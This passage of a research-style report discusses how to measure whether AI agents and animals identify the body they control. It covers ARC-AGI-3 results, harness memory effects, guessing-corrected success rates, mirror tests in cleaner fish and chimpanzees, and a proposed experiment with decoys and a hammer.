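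Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions despite misunderstanding which body it was controlling. On the second level, which required it to match shapes and push objects, it built on this wrong theory and never recovered. GPT-5.5 recognised that it could switch to a second character, but it never stuck with this idea long enough to use it.

These failures did not last long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in one harness and 62.7 percent in another. A *harness* is the software that passes the pictures to the model and its actions back to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes in its replies. The other, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories.

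In a run that scored 98.6 percent with the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and 52 percent fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so this measure excludes the model's reasoning.

The difference between the harnesses matters for self-identification because an agent has to remember what it pressed and what moved. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same memory problem earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes its official score of 7.8 percent to the loss of its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes fixing this by keeping the reasoning and condensing older material instead of cutting it off.

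Astra's results at different reasoning settings fit this explanation. In the standard harness, it scored 17.5 percent with low hidden reasoning but 35.2 percent with none. Perhaps a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the provider adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting.

The latest models' scores confirm that the result was not a fluke. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-3 scores from November 2026 of 100 percent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2. Smaller models scored far lower in October, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82 percent and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81. An earlier Flash model from DeepSeek had won 59 percent of the levels in Botos and colleagues' games. The two DeepSeek percentages measure different things, since ARC-AGI-3 also penalises wasted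 actions, but its designers, like Botos and colleagues, took care to avoid familiar games.

ARC-AGI-3 scores whole games and doesn't isolate self-identification, so an agent could be very slow to find its avatar without any visible effect on its total. In games with an avatar, the player normally has to find it in the first level, which counts for only one fifteenth of the score in a five-level game. If the baseline for that level is 20 actions and an agent wastes another 20 looking for its avatar, it loses three quarters of the credit for the level but only 5 percent of the credit for the game. It still scores 100 percent if it uses 3 percent fewer actions than the baseline on the other four levels.

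Some of the games have no avatar. In s5i5, for example, Astra's notes list coordinates to click on and the effect of each click, such as rotating or extending part of a mechanism. In wa30, the notes include a player, and one entry gives the turn number, the player's position, the direction it is facing and that it is carrying nothing. This comes close to the minimal self that De Freitas and colleagues describe, a body with a place in space and time that the agent treats as its own. Astra probably used the entry to choose its next move, and if so, the entry was also a self-model in the modest sense.

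The entry doesn't show how Astra first found the player. It may have compared movements with key presses or recognised something that looked like a player. The game's recording could help settle this because it contains every action and the frame that followed. A researcher could count the key presses before the first note that names the player, then repeat the game with several identical figures and see whether the count rises as the ideal observer predicts.

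## What success rates and adaptation speed show about a self-model

*Steps to identification* is the number of steps an agent needs before it settles on the right body. One way to measure it is to count key presses until the agent first names its player in its notes. Researchers can combine this measure with the success rate, the time the agent takes to adapt after a change, and the gap between the agent and an ideal observer.

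### Measuring identification

A success rate includes lucky guesses. Suppose an agent picks its own square from four in 70 percent of trials. If it knows the answer in a fraction *k* of the trials and guesses evenly among all *K* squares in the rest, its success rate is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*K*

Solving for *k* gives (*s* − 1/*K*)/(1 − 1/*K*), which is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. In 100 trials, the agent would know the answer 60 times and guess correctly in 10 of the other 40. With only two squares, the same 70 percent would mean it knew the answer in 40 trials.

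The formula is valid only if the agent either knows the answer or has no idea. Another agent might press one key and then pick at random among the squares that moved the right way. With random decoys it would score 68 percent, which the formula converts to knowing the answer in 58 percent of trials. It would actually be certain in only 42 percent, and in nearly all the others it would have ruled out at least one square.

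The formula also assumes that the agent always answers. In the mirror test of Ziliotto and colleagues, Ministral's score with other robots in the room converts to no knowledge, although the model was nearly always right when it chose a cube. A negative *k* means the agent tends to pick a decoy, as the chimpanzee with the altered cursor seems to have done.

Experimenters can't directly observe when an agent identifies its body. They can estimate it by stopping some games after one press, others after two and so on, making the agent choose a square each time, and measuring how the corrected success rate rises with the number of presses. Judging from the agent's steering is less reliable, because an agent that picks a square at random and never reconsiders will steer the right one from the start in a quarter of games, which looks like instant identification.

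An agent may be slow because it presses uninformative keys or because it draws poor conclusions from informative ones. An experimenter can find out which by giving the ideal observer the agent's own record of presses and movements. In the earlier example, where the decoys drift to the right, suppose an agent presses one key and then picks the correct square 35 percent of the time. If it pressed "right", no observer could have done better with that evidence, and the agent's only mistake was its choice of key. If it pressed "left", the ideal observer would have been correct 86 percent of the time, so the agent misread good evidence.

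Adaptation time means little without the agent's score before the change. An agent that was only guessing before a body switch will match its earlier score immediately afterward.

### Reaching the goal without finding the body

Even a perfect win rate doesn't prove that the agent represents which body is its own. It may have learned in training to steer "the leftmost one" or "the dark one". Experimenters can test for this by including games in which a decoy has the cue from training. An agent that relies on the cue will pick the wrong square every time in these games, which is easier to detect than a fall to 25 percent.

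Frequent rewards can also let an agent succeed without identifying the square it controls. If a game gives a small reward whenever that square gets closer to the goal, the agent can keep pressing a key while the rewards arrive and try another when they stop. This rule works whichever square responds, and the agent doesn't need to look at the squares. If the game gives a reward only at the end, the agent can't use this rule.

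Pushing a square into a corner and then counting steps outward wins because it brings every candidate to the goal. On a 7 by 7 grid with the goal in the middle, this takes up to 18 presses, while a player who knew her square would need 3.4 on average. With a limit of ten presses, an agent that tests which square it controls would still have enough time in most games. Experimenters could also remove the walls, so that a square leaving one edge reappears at the opposite edge. A fixed sequence of keys would then move a square by the same amount from any starting cell, so two different starting cells could never lead to the same final cell. The press limit would still be necessary, because a sweep through all 49 cells would eventually cross the goal.

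Disconnecting the keys in some games is a way to check for cues in the movement itself, as in the chimpanzee trials where both cursors were recordings. Ziliotto and colleagues removed the mirror for a similar reason. They find the evidence strongest when a model succeeds, has seen the mirror before deciding and has named the right colour.

### What speed adds

Suppose an engineer freezes an agent's weights and then switches its control from square 1 to square 3. Five steps later, the agent steers square 3 to the goal. Its weights are fixed and the four squares in the picture are identical, so it must be using its memory to identify the square it controls.

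In a *recurrent* network, this memory is the *hidden state*, a list of numbers that the network updates at each step and passes on to the next. *Adaptive Guidance with Reinforcement Meta-Learning* (2019) describes a recurrent policy for guiding a lander. Its weights are fixed after training, but its hidden state still changes with new observations and actions. The policy can therefore adjust to facts that it doesn't observe directly, such as the lander's current mass.

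An agent can sometimes pick out its own square from the current image, without using memory. An agent that has pressed "left" many times has probably pushed its square against the left wall. A network with no memory could then steer whichever square is at that wall and appear to remember which one is its own. An experimenter can check for this by clearing the network's hidden state in the middle of a game and changing nothing else. An agent that relied on memory has to test again which square it controls, while one that relied on the image continues as before.

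*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports a check of this kind on a simulated hand that repeatedly turned a cube. The time per turn rose sharply just after the researchers cleared the policy's hidden state, which serves as its memory. They had predicted this for a policy that learns by updating its memory. The hand didn't become as slow as it was at the start of a trial, because it was already holding the cube in a better position. In other trials, the researchers changed the physics of the simulation or broke a random joint after the tenth and thirtieth turns.

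Experimenters could go further by saving the hidden state from a game in which the agent controls square 3 and loading it into a game with the same picture in which the agent controls square 1. If the agent then tries to steer square 3 until it sees evidence that it controls square 1, the hidden state both contains information about which square the agent controls and guides its choices.

Looking inside the network can only show that the information is there. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes policies that keep their hidden state when the environment resets between episodes. Once such a policy has identified its task, its hidden state settles into a repeating loop whose shape depends on the task. In a game with several bodies, a researcher could check whether the loop differs depending on which square the agent controls.

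Slow recovery is much weaker evidence of a self-model. An agent that needs thousands of weight updates after a switch may just have learned a new habit, such as steering square 3, by trial and error. An experimenter can test this by switching control back and forth between the same two squares. An agent that tracks control should adapt within a few steps every time, but one that relearns will probably need thousands of updates again. The test should measure how much experience the agent needs, not whether its weights change, because some networks, like the self-adjusting ones for damaged robots, change their own connections as they move.

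### Fast agents with very little self

The ideal observer for the four squares stores only four probabilities. No agent can identify its square faster on average, yet the calculation doesn't involve the body's shape, its past or what it can do. An agent could therefore achieve a perfect adaptation time by tracking only one variable, the index of the square it controls.

Training can produce such trackers for all kinds of variables. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) considers agents with memory that train on many tasks, each with a hidden variable the agent has to infer. An agent that learns to minimize its losses will behave just like an observer that holds probabilities for this variable. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this on prediction tasks and bandit tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). In a bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses among options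 with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like ideal ones, and their internal workings were similar in that one system could approximately simulate the other. So ordinary training can produce near-ideal performance whether the hidden variable is the agent's own body or the payoff of a slot machine.

A more general self-model should be useful for more than one task. According to *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (2022), conventional reinforcement learning models the self and the task together, while an agent with a separate self-model can reuse it when the task changes. The paper suggests that simple organisms with few tasks can manage with one combined model, and that separating the two helps more as organisms become more complex. The grid game has one task and a body with four possible actions, so an agent has little to gain from developing a separate self-model.

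Khvatov also looks for reuse in animals. He counts evidence from an agency task as strong if the animal behaves differently when its control changes, corrects itself when the feedback is wrong and transfers what it knows to new situations. The experiment must also include a control condition with the same rewards but no link to the animal's actions. He calls the evidence suggestive if the animal is sensitive to the link but the control conditions are limited, and weak if ordinary reward learning, novelty or accidental cues could explain the result. By this standard, a fast recovery on the grid is suggestive until the agent also uses the information elsewhere.

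### Two readings of a pass

Psychologists have long disagreed over a similar ambiguity in the mirror test. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) reviews both positions. Gallup took a pass as evidence that an animal has a mental representation of itself, and later argued that it also implies an understanding of other minds and of death. The primatologist Frans de Waal's "self-concept" is close to Gallup's first claim. The psychologists Alain Morin and Robert Mitchell proposed that an animal could pass by matching the movements it feels with those it sees.

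*Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes Mitchell's two theories of mirror self-recognition. In the first, an animal is likely to recognise itself if it can match felt and seen movement and understands how mirrors work. The second doesn't require this matching. The animal must understand how mirrors work, understand that objects, including its own body, continue to exist when out of sight, and recognise a body part as belonging to a whole body. It can then reason that if the mirror shows its hand, the rest of the figure must be its own body. Hoffmann and colleagues add that timing can partly replace a self-image. An animal could learn from movement that the figure is its reflection, and then need only an image of its face to notice the mark.

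Pigeons provide good evidence that matching movements is a separate ability from self-recognition. *Mirror Self-Recognition in Pigeons* describes earlier work in which pigeons learned to tell a live video of themselves from a recording. Yet they don't spontaneously recognise themselves in mirrors, and the paper suggests that they detect the match between their own movements and those they see without concluding that they are looking at themselves. A test with replay decoys measures a similar ability to the one pigeons showed with live and recorded video.

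Lanillos and colleagues describe their robot's success in front of a mirror as a sensorimotor process without conscious self-recognition. They accept that the robot would mistake a perfectly synchronised twin for itself, but point out that people would also feel in control of an arm that always moved as they intended. They quote an objection by James Anderson and Gallup that programming a machine to reproduce some features of self-recognition doesn't mean that the underlying mechanism is the same. The objection is a fair reason not to infer an animal's mechanism from a robot's, but the robot still shows that an agent can succeed in front of a mirror by matching alone.

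The best evidence for a mental self-image comes from the cleaner wrasse, a small fish. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (*Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, 2023) tested the fish with photographs, which can't match a viewer's movements. Fish that had never seen a mirror often attacked photographs of both themselves and strangers. After passing the mirror test, they became less aggressive towards photographs of themselves and of their own face on a stranger's body, but still attacked those of a stranger's face on their own body.

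The fish may have become less aggressive just because they got used to the face in the mirror. This is harder to argue for a second experiment, in which the researchers showed unmarked fish a photograph of a fish with a parasite-like brown spot on its throat. Fish with experience of mirrors scraped their own throats if the photograph was of themselves, but not if it was of a stranger.

Morin (2023), in *Self-awareness in fish?*, replies that some unknown mechanism might explain the results without a mental image, and that such an image would be only a tiny part of self-awareness. The second point is stronger, because one can object to almost any finding by suggesting an unknown mechanism.

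Frans de Waal argued in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019) that the fish in an earlier study of the same species behaved ambiguously and that the marks irritated their skin. Later tests count against irritation as the whole explanation. According to Kohda's 2025 review, 37 of 38 fish scraped off brown marks in the standard set-up, but none of ten did so when the mark was blue or green, although its size, material and position were the same.

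The photograph test has no equivalent on the grid, because an agent cannot recognise itself in a still picture of four identical squares. Experimenters made the candidates identical, which removed the evidence that could favour a self-image. Success in a cursor test therefore supports the simpler reading that the subject matches movements with its own actions. The Royal Society notice presented the Kyoto result as showing that chimpanzees have a sense of "self", which is accurate only if this means recognising the effects of one's own actions.

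Quick success doesn't establish whether an animal has a self-model either. *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* tested nine fish that had never seen a mirror and inferred from their quick success that they were already self-aware. But a fish that was already good at matching the movements it sees to its own would also succeed quickly. The robot Nico needed only one arm movement to classify its reflection as its own.

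### The reply that a tracker is already a self-model

Even on the simpler reading, a variable meaning "this body is mine" could still count as a very small self-model. *Naturalizing Sense of Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach* similarly treats the ability to tell one's own actions from those of others as the core of the self. In *Building a robotic self*, Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026) say that a robot's minimal self should include mechanisms to determine at least whether a body is its own and whether it caused an event. They deliberately leave out conscious experience.

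The same calculation could find out which of four lamps a wall switch controls, and nobody would call the lamp part of the person pressing the switch. The controlled square has a different role, because the agent acts from the square's position, gains when the square reaches the goal and loses when something happens to it. If the agent uses the tracked variable in these ways, it is reasonable to call the variable a self-model in this report's modest sense. An agent that uses the variable only to name a square when asked has something closer to knowledge about the lamp.

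In *MARTI-5*, Pivovarov and Shumsky (2025) built an agent that learns to separate itself from its environment and plays the Atari games Pong and Breakout. They consider this separation necessary but not sufficient for self-awareness. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* makes a similar distinction among conscious animals. It treats registering a difference between self and other as a minimal grade of selfhood, and awareness of one's body as a persisting object as a higher one. A tracker that starts afresh in every game represents nothing that persists beyond that game.

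### What a failure means

An agent can fail a self-identification test because it never had suitable training. *Multisensory integration and belief in the self* notes that macaques lack innate mirror self-recognition but can acquire it through training and habituation. Their initial failure was therefore little evidence of what they could learn. Similarly, an artificial agent that always controlled the same square in training has had no reason to learn to search for the one it controls.

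An agent can reason well and still lack memory. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored far lower on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness discarded its hidden reasoning. An experimenter who had used only that harness might have attributed the whole shortfall to the model.

The agent may also fail because it has too little to gain from responding. The fish with blue marks presumably saw them as clearly as other fish saw brown ones, but a blue spot doesn't look like a parasite. Kohda and colleagues also write in their review that gorillas may fail because they avoid looking at faces, and that only about 30 to 40 percent of individual great apes, elephants and magpies pass, although their species count as successful.

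On the grid, one can calculate when an agent does better to guess which square it controls than to press keys to find out. Suppose the agent has to name its square among four, the decoys move randomly, the keys work reliably, and the agent loses one point per press. If it loses less than about 2.3 points for a wrong answer, it should guess immediately. It will then be right 25 percent of the time, the same as an agent that is unable to find its square.

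When an agent fails, experimenters can test what may be missing by making one change at a time. They can raise the penalty for a wrong answer, give the agent a list of its past presses and the movements that followed, or train it on games in which control varies. If a small change fixes the failure, the agent probably had most of the ability already. If the agent still fails with all three, the more likely cause is its design or the way it learns.

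### A test that combines the controls

Butz and colleagues propose an experiment in which success depends on the agent knowing which arm is its own. The agent sees three arms on a screen, two of them fake, and a hammer appears over one of the three. The agent's sense of its arm's position should be too imprecise to tell it which arm is its own, so it has to raise a finger and see which arm responds. It should then pull its arm away if the hammer is above it, and otherwise keep still.

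An agent that always pulls away never gets hit, so the scoring has to penalize unnecessary moves. In a version with four squares, an agent could lose three points for a hit and one point for an unnecessary move. An agent that always moves then loses an average of 0.75 points per game, and so does one that never moves. An agent that correctly identifies its own square loses nothing.

The experimenter can also use the hammer to test whether the agent reuses what it knows. The agent trains on two games. In one, it steers a square among three decoys, and control sometimes switches. In the other, it has a single square and learns to move when a hammer appears over that square, but not when the hammer appears over an empty cell. The agent first sees the hammer and the decoys together in the test.

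The experimenter freezes the agent's weights before the test. The agent keeps its memory during a game but not between games, so every game is a first attempt. The decoys are kinds it did not see in training, such as recordings from comparable situations and copies with separate randomness. Position and colour are unrelated to which body the agent controls, the grid has no walls, and the number of presses is limited.

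In half of the games, control switches once, without warning. After a varying number of further steps, all the squares stop, the hammer appears over one of them, and the agent can press one key or do nothing. In games without a switch, the experimenter can count how often the agent abandons its square for no reason. In a few games the keys are disconnected throughout, so the agent should do no better than the two fixed habits.

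For comparison, if the keys are reliable and the decoys move randomly, an ideal observer needs an average of 1.9 steps after a switch to be certain which square the keys now control. Recordings and copies can take longer to rule out, so the experimenter should recalculate the figure for the decoys in each game.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Steers well with random decoys, badly with recordings | It recognises random movement instead of checking what responds |
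| Protects its old square long after a switch | It identifies its square once and stops checking |
| Steers the new square within a few steps, but handles the hammer no better than a fixed habit | It has a narrow tracker that serves only steering |
| Protects the new square within a few steps | It has a variable for its own body that serves more than one task |

An agent that steers well but can't handle the hammer may only need practice at combining the two games. The experimenter can unfreeze its weights, train it with the hammer and the decoys together, and compare it with an agent that has learned only the hammer game. If the tracker can be reused at all, the agent that already has one should learn the combined game much faster.
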